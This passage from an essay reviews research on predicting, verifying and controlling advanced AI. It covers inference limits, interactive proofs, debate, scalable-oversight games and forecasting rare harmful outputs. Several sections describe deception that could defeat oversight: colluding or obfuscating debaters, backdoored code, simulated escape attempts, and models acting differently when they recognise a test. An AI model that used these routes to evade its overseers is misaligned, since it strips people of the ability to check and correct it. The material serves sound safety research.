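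One cell of Rule 30 is still easy to control. A white cell stays white at the next step whenever its two neighbours match, so someone who can repaint the left-hand neighbour before each step can keep the cell white forever by copying the right-hand neighbour's colour. She doesn't need to know what the rest of the row will look like a thousand steps later. Some forecasts also remain easy. For example, a change to one cell can't affect a cell 100 places away in fewer than 100 steps.

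Irreducibility is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to know everything an agent will do, but less of a problem if she wants to keep one feature of its behaviour fixed and can act directly on whatever determines that feature.

The six claims can now be judged separately:

| Claim | Verdict | Condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever can predict a thing has a model of it | Holds | A very crude model is enough |
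| Whoever has a model of a thing can predict it | Holds under conditions | Long-range forecasts can fail even when the rule is known exactly |
| Whoever can predict a thing can control it | Fails | Eclipses; a chess player who knows she will lose |
| Whoever has a model of a thing can control it | Fails | Eclipses |
| Whoever can control a thing has a model of it | Holds under conditions | Only some kinds of control require a detailed model |
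| Whoever can control a thing can predict it | Holds under conditions | The controller must foresee the effects of her corrections, but not what would happen without them |

The five-step argument about superintelligence uses only the first of these claims, as premise 3, and the last, as premise 2. The argument can still hold if prediction, modelling and control are not equivalent, but it requires the agent to be unpredictable in the particular respects that matter for control.

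### Wolpert's inference devices

The strongest formal link between these abilities comes from David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he argues that devices for observing, predicting, remembering and controlling share one mathematical structure. He calls anything with this structure an inference device.

His framework starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history, a device has a setup, X, which includes the question someone asks it, and a conclusion, Y, which is either yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value Γ could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history where the device has that setup.

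Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with three possible histories. It is easier to follow if Γ is the state of the sky at noon:

| History | Setup | Conclusion | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | Clear |
| b | 2 | No | Clear |
| c | 1 | No | Cloudy |

Setup 1 always gives the right answer to "Will it be clear?" Setup 2 always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?", because setup 2 occurs only in history b. The device therefore infers the state of the sky. This standard for inference is very lenient, and Wolpert accepts that it gives a device credit for answers that are right by accident. The leniency makes his negative results stronger, because they hold even under this standard.

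The first result is that every device fails to infer something. For example, a device asked whether its answer to this very question will be no is wrong whether it answers yes or no. Wolpert presents this as a reply to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could foresee the whole future from the present positions of things and the forces on them. The result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it applies even to computers of unlimited power. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first gets wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the pair is itself a device.

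The second result is that two distinguishable devices can't infer each other, although one of them may be able to infer the other. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose Alice and Bob are such devices and each can infer the other's conclusion. Someone asks Bob whether Alice will say yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will say no. If both are right, Bob says yes exactly when Alice does, and Alice says yes exactly when Bob says no. Bob would then say yes exactly when he says no, which is impossible.

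A third result covers a more demanding ability, which Wolpert calls strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any setup and correctly answer questions about the conclusion the other then reaches, much as one computer can emulate another. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they aren't distinguishable. Wolpert jokingly calls his results a "monotheism theorem", since a universe can contain at most one such universal device.

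These results concern guaranteed correctness, but Wolpert also proves a probabilistic version. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. If two devices each have two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies at inferring each other is at most 1/4. For example, both can reach 1/2 if each is always right about one of its two questions and no better than chance on the other.

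### Why a shared structure isn't an equivalence

Wolpert's framework can cover both a thermometer and a heater, but his definition of control distinguishes measuring a room's temperature from changing it. A device controls a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, it can force the true answer to be yes or no as required and also reach that answer as its own conclusion. Control therefore implies inference, but not the reverse.

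Wolpert uses the term semi-control for forcing a quantity to take any desired value without necessarily knowing which value it has taken. He thinks this falls short of control in the ordinary sense. So control requires knowledge partly because he defines it that way. The knowledge doesn't have to be foresight, since the definition of inference ignores the order of events and a device can infer something by observing it afterwards.

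Because control implies inference, no device can control itself and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. These limits are less alarming than they sound, because two devices can still semi-control each other. For example, two rooms could be wired so that each light switch works the lamp in the other room. Each occupant can then force the other's lamp on or off. If the lamps are the devices' conclusions, neither device can infer the other, because a lamp gives no information about the lamp in the other room. Similarly, an overseer and a machine could each have a working off switch for the other.

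Control in Wolpert's sense also requires more than keeping a machine's effects within a chosen set of outcomes. A guard who can keep a door shut but can't open it doesn't control the door in Wolpert's sense, though keeping it shut may be all she needs to do.

None of his results depend on how intelligent the predictor is, so they limit a superintelligence as much as a person. A machine can't infallibly predict its own answers to every question. If the setups of a machine and its overseer are independent, at most one of them can infallibly predict the other's conclusions, and the theorem doesn't determine which, if either, can. A wide capability gap would probably favour the machine, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

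The limits may also matter little in practice. Wolpert proves that for any single quantity there is a possible device that infers it, and he notes that people often care only about a particular set of questions.

### Kalman's duality

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman found an exact equivalence between an estimation problem and a control problem. Estimation means working out a system's hidden state from noisy measurements, as a navigation system does with a ship's position. The equivalence holds for linear systems with noise that follows a bell curve and penalties that rise with the square of the error.

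For a system with a single variable that grows at rate a when left alone, the two problems lead to these equations:

Control: −dV/dt = q + 2aV − (b²/ρ)V²

Estimation: dΣ/dt = c² + 2aΣ − (h²/δ²)Σ²

In the first equation, V measures the penalty for the system being away from its target, q sets the penalty for being off target, b is the strength of the controls, and ρ sets the penalty for using them. In the second, Σ is the uncertainty that remains in the best estimate, c² is the size of random disturbances to the system, h is the strength of the measured signal, and δ² is the measurement noise.

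The equations for control and estimation have the same form. In the control problem, if a = 1, q = 3 and b = ρ = 1, then V settles at 3, because 3 + 6 − 9 = 0. In an estimation problem with a = 1, c² = 3 and h = δ = 1, the remaining uncertainty is also 3, for the same reason. A heavily penalised control in one problem corresponds to a noisy measurement in the other. The controller works backwards in time from the result she wants, while the estimator works forwards from the data.

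*Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (Kim and Mehta, 2024) describes Kalman's method for converting between estimation and control problems in systems with several variables. The method replaces the matrix that governs the system with its transpose, exchanges inputs and outputs, and reverses time. An observer can work out the full state of the original system if and only if a controller can steer the transformed system to any state.

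For example, someone who records only the position of a car on a straight road can also work out its speed, but someone who sees only the speedometer can never work out where the car started. In the matching control problems, someone who can change the car's speed can bring it to any position and speed, but someone who could only shift its position directly could never change its speed.

Kalman's duality pairs an estimation problem about one system with a control problem about a different system, which lets engineers reuse their mathematics. It doesn't imply that an overseer who can estimate a system's state can also control that system. A passenger with a satellite navigation device may know where a car is and how fast it is going, but be unable to stop it because its brakes have failed.

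Researchers disagree about how far the duality between estimation and control extends beyond linear systems. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov argues that Kalman's version depends on the linear setting and proposes a different duality that also covers some nonlinear systems. Even then, control problems are the larger class, and only some have matching estimation problems. Kim and Mehta reply that the main obstacle is reversing time, which becomes difficult when a controller may use only past observations.

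In *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, Mehta (2026) claims to have extended Kalman's duality to systems that move randomly among a finite number of hidden states and emit observable signals. His extension concerns whether an observer who starts with the wrong beliefs will eventually correct them. It is a substantial exception to the idea that Kalman's duality works only for linear systems, but like Kalman's original, it pairs an estimation problem with a separate control problem.

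Even if prediction and control are not exactly equivalent, engineers can also borrow methods from one for the other. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) notes that methods for combining weather models with observations minimise much the same kind of objective function as a common control method. It proposes adapting one of these forecasting methods to control chaotic systems.

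### Can an agent control more than it can predict?

Some people who write about superintelligence think that an agent can control the world only as far as it can predict it. They argue that an agent chooses actions for their expected results, so if chaos makes those results unpredictable, its plans should fail. Others reply that people often deal with unpredictable things by making prediction unnecessary. For example, a skilled pinball player tries to trap the ball on a flipper, where its motion is simple, so that she doesn't have to predict how it would bounce around the table.

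Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "predict". With readings accurate to 0.0001, the observer of the logistic map can't say where x will be in 20 steps if she leaves the system alone. If she keeps correcting it, she can say that x will be close to 0.75 in 20 steps or 20 million. So she can control the system for far longer than she could forecast it uncontrolled, but she can still predict the result of her continued control.

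This works only while she keeps making corrections. Near 0.75 the map doubles any deviation at every step, so she needs an average of at least one bit of new information per step to hold x there. If she could take a reading and make a correction only once every 13 steps, her readings would be too inaccurate to hold x in place.

A superintelligence would face the same limits. With an instrument a million times more accurate, it could forecast the logistic map only about 20 steps further. If human brains amplify small disturbances in a similar way, even a very capable machine might be unable to predict what a particular person will do next year. This could make it harder for the machine to manipulate people with a long plan fixed in advance.

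Chaos would be much less of an obstacle to a machine that stayed in contact with the person. A confidence trickster doesn't have to foresee a whole conversation, because he can respond to each thing his victim says. Chaos would limit the machine more if it had only one chance to act, or if the person stopped reading its messages.

Frequent corrections can also help a less capable controller against a more capable one. For example, a thermostat can restore a room's temperature after a genius changes it, if the genius can only open a window for one minute every hour. But this advantage depends on speed, and a machine that responds in milliseconds will usually be able to make corrections faster than a human overseer.

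## Can an overseer check work it could not have done?

An overseer who is too slow to correct a machine as it acts may still be able to check its work before anyone uses it. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, because finding it may mean going through many candidates, while checking it means looking at only one. For example, someone who tries the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but can confirm it with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the difference is so large that much of the internet's encryption relies on it.

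### Checking a calculation with coin tosses

Suppose a machine has multiplied two matrices, A and B, each a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and claims that the product is C. By the schoolbook method, each of the million entries in the product takes 1,000 multiplications, so the whole job takes a billion. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check the answer. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 13*, sets out the steps:

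1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a list, r, of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final lists match, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, and the test does this three times, so one round takes about 3 million.

The two lists always match if C is correct, and match at most half the time if it is wrong. Let E = AB − C be the matrix of errors, and suppose one of its entries, e, isn't zero. The lists can match only if the row of E containing e gives zero when multiplied by r. If the coin for e is tossed last, the other entries in the row, multiplied by their coin tosses, already add up to some number s. The total will be s if the last coin gives 0 and s + e if it gives 1. At most one of these totals can be zero, so the test catches the error at least half the time.

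Repeating the check with fresh coin tosses gives the overseer another chance to catch an error. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, notes that k rounds cut the chance of accepting a wrong answer to at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the schoolbook total, and a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all.

This limit applies to every wrong answer, even one that a superintelligence has chosen to deceive the overseer, provided the machine hands over C before it has access to the coin tosses. If it had all 20 lists in advance, it could easily produce a wrong C that passed every round. With that precaution, the overseer has excellent grounds for relying on a million numbers that she couldn't have predicted. So if premise 4 refers to predicting actions, it fails here, as it does with lifts.

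### A weak verifier and an all-powerful prover

Computer scientists have extended this idea to much harder questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time and doesn't trust the prover, but it can toss coins and ask questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with some small probability.

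Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s, and László Babai independently developed a similar idea. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course on computational complexity, results from 1987 suggested that interaction might not add much to ordinary written proofs, but discoveries between 27 November and 26 December 1989 showed that it adds a great deal.

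The main tool is the sum-check protocol. It can establish how many combinations of yes-or-no values make a logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many for anyone to go through.

The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. For "x or y", the polynomial is F(x, y) = x + y − xy. Adding F over the four combinations of 0 and 1 gives 3, because "x or y" is true in three cases. Suppose a dishonest prover claims the total is 4. The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

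1. The verifier asks the prover to add up F over both values of x, leaving y as a variable. The correct answer is y + 1. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 3, so sending it would expose the lie immediately. The prover sends 2y + 1 instead, because its values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random value of y from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover's expression gives 15, so the prover is now committed to the claim that F(0, 7) + F(1, 7) = 15.
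3. The verifier works out this sum, which is 7 + 1 = 8, and rejects the claim.

The verifier would have missed the lie only by picking y = 0, where 2y + 1 and y + 1 are equal. With more variables, the verifier repeats the first two steps, removing one variable each time. A prover who starts with a false claim almost always has to defend another false claim in the next round, until only one variable is left and the verifier can do the sum. The chance that the verifier misses a lie is at most dn/p, where d is the degree of the polynomial, n is the number of variables, and p is the prime used in place of 101. For a formula that combines 100 conditions on three variables each, with 100 variables in all and a prime of about 2¹⁰⁰, this chance is less than one in 10²⁵.

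Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that interactive proofs let a verifier check answers in polynomial time for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problems that can be checked this way form the class IP, and those that can be solved with polynomial memory form the class PSPACE.

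PSPACE includes some questions about perfect play, such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A verifier that plays Hex badly could therefore become almost certain that the first player has a winning strategy. PSPACE also includes the question of whether a program with m bits of memory will ever open a safe. Running the program to find out could take 2^m steps, but with a powerful enough prover, the verifier's work would grow only as a power of m.

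So a wide capability gap doesn't by itself prevent checking, even when the stronger party is dishonest. But an honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computation to answer the verifier's questions. A superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics, so for many of these problems it might be unable to do that computation. Shamir's theorem also implies that no single prover can convince such a verifier of answers to problems outside PSPACE. Two provers who can't communicate can do more, because the verifier can compare their answers, as detectives do when they question suspects in separate rooms.

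### Checking AI mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians use Lean, a programming language in which people can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. The check doesn't depend on how clever or honest the proof's author is.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. The equations describe how fluids move. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising it (translating it into a language such as Lean) and verifying it took another 17.

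OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, including answers to hundreds of open questions, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 42% of the main results came with Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

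Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error in one had invalidated its central argument and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialism, found seven relevant, and found only one with a formal verification. Another mathematician was overwhelmed just reading the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages. Without formal verification in Lean, experts have to check every proof themselves, and a machine can produce proofs much faster than they can read them.

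People who use Lean still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. A theorem about all flows with a certain property is worthless if someone has defined the property so that no flow has it. Checking the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, but people can get it wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the Lean code does contain a different, valid proof, mathematicians have good grounds to believe the theorem but weaker grounds to believe the argument OpenAI published for it.

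People can also be sure of a result without understanding it. Melissa Lee of Monash University says that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. In late October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Outsiders can't check the 1,147-page proof, whatever tools they have, because OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists, who "would like to be convinced that it is correct", decides what to do with it.

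A verified theorem is also poor evidence about the system that found it. A model that proves theorems honestly because Lean would reject an invalid proof might behave differently when nobody can check its answers.

### Claims that nobody can state exactly

Freivalds' test, the sum-check protocol and Lean all require an exact statement of the claim, such as "AB = C". Nobody knows how to state "this plan is safe" that exactly.

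Suppose a machine redesigns a city's drains. Engineers could ask for a proof that no street will have more than 20 centimetres of water in a storm of a given size. But the proof would be about a model of the city, and the real streets could still flood if the model omits the leaves that block the drains every autumn. A safe design must also avoid harms that nobody thought to list, such as polluted groundwater.

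An overseer can still gain a lot by having the machine prove the claims about its plan that she can state exactly, because she can then spend her time on the rest, although the rest includes side effects she doesn't know about.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 in an attempt to extend interactive proofs to questions that people have to judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human decides which has made the better case. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) summarise the original theoretical result, which is that a judge with polynomial time can get correct answers to any question in PSPACE if both debaters play as well as possible.

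Debate can let a judge assess a claim without checking all the work behind it, because the opponent chooses what the judge examines. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a company with 1,024 shops made a profit of £5 million last year. Its opponent asks for separate totals for two groups of 512 shops. At least one of these totals must be wrong, or they won't add up to £5 million. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks for totals for each half of that group. After ten rounds they are arguing about one shop, and the judge only has to check that shop's books.

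This works only if the opponent can tell which half contains the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the flaw without an enormous amount of computation. For example, a debater might argue that a bridge is sound with a calculation of 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because similar bridges have collapsed, but be unable to find the faulty step. The judge sees a long argument that nobody has refuted. She can't reject an argument just because the opponent vaguely calls it flawed, or dishonest debaters could defeat correct arguments the same way.

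Theorists have tried to reduce the computation that honest debaters need. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed "doubly-efficient" debate, in which the debaters as well as the judge run in polynomial time. In 2025 they proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. If the prover disagrees, it has to challenge a particular estimate. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument.

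This protocol assumes stability, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the overall answer. The bridge argument could easily violate this assumption. If each of its 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance. If each step has a 99.99% chance, the whole argument has a 90% chance. An estimator that can't distinguish 99.9% from 99.99% can't tell whether to believe the conclusion. So the protocol may work well when small errors in the estimates don't affect the conclusion, but a dishonest debater would prefer arguments where they do.

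Debate also assumes that the debaters compete, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some false answers may also be easier to argue for than the truth. Exact proofs avoid this second problem because a verifier who follows the protocol, unlike a human judge, can't be swayed by rhetoric.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach, called weak-to-strong generalization, is to train a strong system on a weaker one's judgments and hope that it outperforms the weaker one. Collin Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that this sometimes happens.

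A student can sometimes become more accurate than its teacher. Suppose a teacher misidentifies one bird in ten when labelling photographs for a student who already knows a lot about birds. The student may realise that the labels are meant to name species and identify most of the birds correctly. This works best if the teacher's mistakes are random. If the teacher labels every female blackbird as a thrush, the student may learn to do so too.

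A human overseer of a superintelligence would make systematic mistakes, such as approving plans that merely look good. The superintelligence might learn to produce whatever the overseer would approve. Researchers can detect this in experiments because they have the correct answers, but the overseer wouldn't have them.

### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who plays the overseer, and a Houdini, who tries to get past it. Language models played both roles in four games:

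- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard has to choose the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a program so that it passes its normal tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third language model narrates the events and decides who wins.

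Engels and colleagues had the models play against each other and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They compared these ratings with the model's general Elo, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at each game to stay flat until a model is good enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line as general Elo increases, and level off when extra intelligence no longer helps. The results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern fairly well.

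The four oversight games gave different results, shown here with the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general Elo is 400 points above the Guard's:

| Game | Effect of higher general Elo | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
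| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for Debate suggests that the judge would gain almost nothing from the debate, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. This estimate can't be compared directly with the much lower ones for the other games, because a Guard who played those at random would almost never win.

These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success together. If each extra point of general Elo adds one point of skill for both Guards and Houdinis, the chance that n checks all succeed is

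P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s − g + g/n)/400))ⁿ

Here g is the gap in general Elo between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and s is the Houdini's rating at the game minus the Guard's.

A chain of overseers helps only when checking is easier than cheating. If g is 800 and s is zero, the game strongly favours Guards over Houdinis of the same general ability. One check then succeeds half the time, two checks both succeed 83% of the time, and five all succeed 88% of the time, which is the best possible result. If s is also 800, Guards and Houdinis of the same general ability are evenly matched. One check then succeeds about 1% of the time, and adding a second makes success slightly less likely.

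The percentages in the table are extrapolations. The models' general Elos ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and even the best model is far behind those of late 2026. The models cheated only because Engels and colleagues told them to. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. In Wargames, stronger models did not win more often, possibly because they all tried much the same strategies or because of how the narrator judged them. A superintelligence might improve at deception in ways that none of these models did.

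The study is probably more useful for its method than for its numbers. The theorem about towers of supervisors concerns certainty, whereas an overseer could in principle use this method to estimate her odds and find out which kinds of checking give her an advantage. She would need very good odds if she had to succeed repeatedly, because with a 1% risk of failure each time, the chance of no failures drops to a half after 69 checks.

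### When should the machine ask?

No overseer can check everything a fast machine does, so she also has to decide when to check. Overman and Bayati model this as a game between an AI agent and a human, who both choose at the same time at each step. The agent either acts on its own ("play") or offers the decision to the human ("ask"). The human either lets it proceed ("trust") or examines what it wants to do ("oversee"). She can change the agent's action or shut it down only if the agent asks and she oversees.

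The main theorem is that, under two assumptions, if the agent benefits from switching from asking to acting alone in some situation, the switch can't leave the human worse off.

The first assumption is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that a single quantity, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever only one player changes its behaviour, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as the potential does. So if the agent gains by acting alone, the potential rises.

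The human's expected reward equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The second assumption is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking questions. If the potential rises as well, the human's expected reward can't fall. The assumption could be false if the human is a trainee who learns her job by answering the agent's questions.

The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Overman and Bayati's simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, so anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. They present the assumptions as a specification for designers. But an agent that learns may not pursue the reward its designers chose, like the robot that learned to prefer red ground, and the theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

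The paper also proves a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much the players care about the future. In one of the paper's experiments, γ is 0.99. A difference of 0.1 per step would then allow a loss of up to 40, nearly as large as the experiment's penalty of 50 for a dangerous step. Small disagreements can therefore make the guarantee almost useless over a long period.

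In that experiment, an agent crosses a grid by a route it learned before the researchers added lava. The human can see lava but doesn't know the way, so when she intervenes she picks a random safe move. With training, the rate of dangerous steps fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. So an overseer who is much worse than the agent at finding the route can still keep the agent safe.

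A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant carries out vague instructions with tools such as email and payment services. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, played the agent and its "human" overseer. They trained on 114 scenarios, and the researchers tested them on the other 30. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer learned to intervene at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. Nobody has yet shown that real people would learn to coordinate with an agent this well.

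In both experiments, oversight worked whenever the two players used it. The human on the grid always recognised lava, and in the tool scenarios the researchers had specified which steps were risky and made joint oversight of those steps safe. The agent learned when to ask someone who could recognise the danger. Asking helps much less if the overseer, like the eleventh-century man with the air conditioner, can't recognise the danger.

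## How well are today's AI systems predicted and contained?

No AI system is yet vastly smarter than people in every domain, so nobody can test the five-step argument directly. But some systems can already prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove, and the companies that build these systems have to predict and contain them. Their failures are stronger evidence than their successes, because a wider capability gap would probably make both tasks harder, and methods that work now may stop working.

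### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company that releases a language model can't predict each answer, but it wants to know how often the model will do something harmful. This is hard to estimate when the harm is rare. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries will probably not appear in the tests, but will happen about a thousand times in every billion queries after release.

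In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate such failures before they occur. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. They measure the chance of a dangerous answer to each test query, then track how the highest chance grows with the number of queries. If p is the highest chance among n queries, −log p shrinks roughly as a power of n.

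Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the chance will be about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 500, for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. A developer could therefore use 1,000 test queries to foresee harmful answers at larger scales, even if none of the test queries had produced one when asked once.

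Jones and colleagues tried this kind of forecasting on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

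They also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as an instruction to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. They warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open situations.

This method predicts outcomes without predicting individual actions. The forecaster doesn't need to know why the model fails or which query will make it fail, just as an insurer doesn't need to know whose house will burn down. But the method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, which may not hold, because attackers change their approach when one fails and people find new uses for a new model. Jones and colleagues didn't study such changes, and the largest deployments they simulated were about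 a thousand times the size of their tests.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how researchers at OpenAI tried to make the test queries more realistic. They use the beginnings of anonymised conversations with a recently released model to simulate the release of a new one. This also helps them find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. However, the best forecasts come from the company that wants to release the model, because the conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't get them.

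### Are the mistakes consistent?

A clock that is always ten minutes fast is still useful to someone who knows about the error. A clock that is sometimes ten minutes fast and sometimes ten minutes slow is much less useful, although its average error is zero. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of clock AI systems resemble. They split a model's error into two parts:

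error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, like the first clock's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts at the same task. They call variance divided by total error the model's incoherence. Incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This is partly because difficult questions take longer. But even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than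 smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures would make an AI's actions harder to predict, but they might make it easier to control, because an agent that keeps changing direction is less likely to carry out a long plan against its overseer.

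The measure can mislead, though, because it is a proportion. If a better model cuts bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, its total error falls from 10 to 2 while its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. It makes fewer mistakes of both kinds and surprises its overseer less often. An overseer can also reduce variance by averaging several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But averaging isn't possible when the first attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting a company's records.

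The conclusion also depends on the tasks. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no important difference between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong thing more consistently.

### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts a model's later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Similarly, a driving examiner can be misled by a learner who checks every mirror during the test but never afterwards.

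Models have become good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. All the models guessed "test" too often.

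Other researchers count how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports a rise from about 2% to 20.6%. These figures probably understate how well models can detect tests. In *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot*, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested about 21% of the time, but picked out the test transcript 79% of the time when shown it beside a real one.

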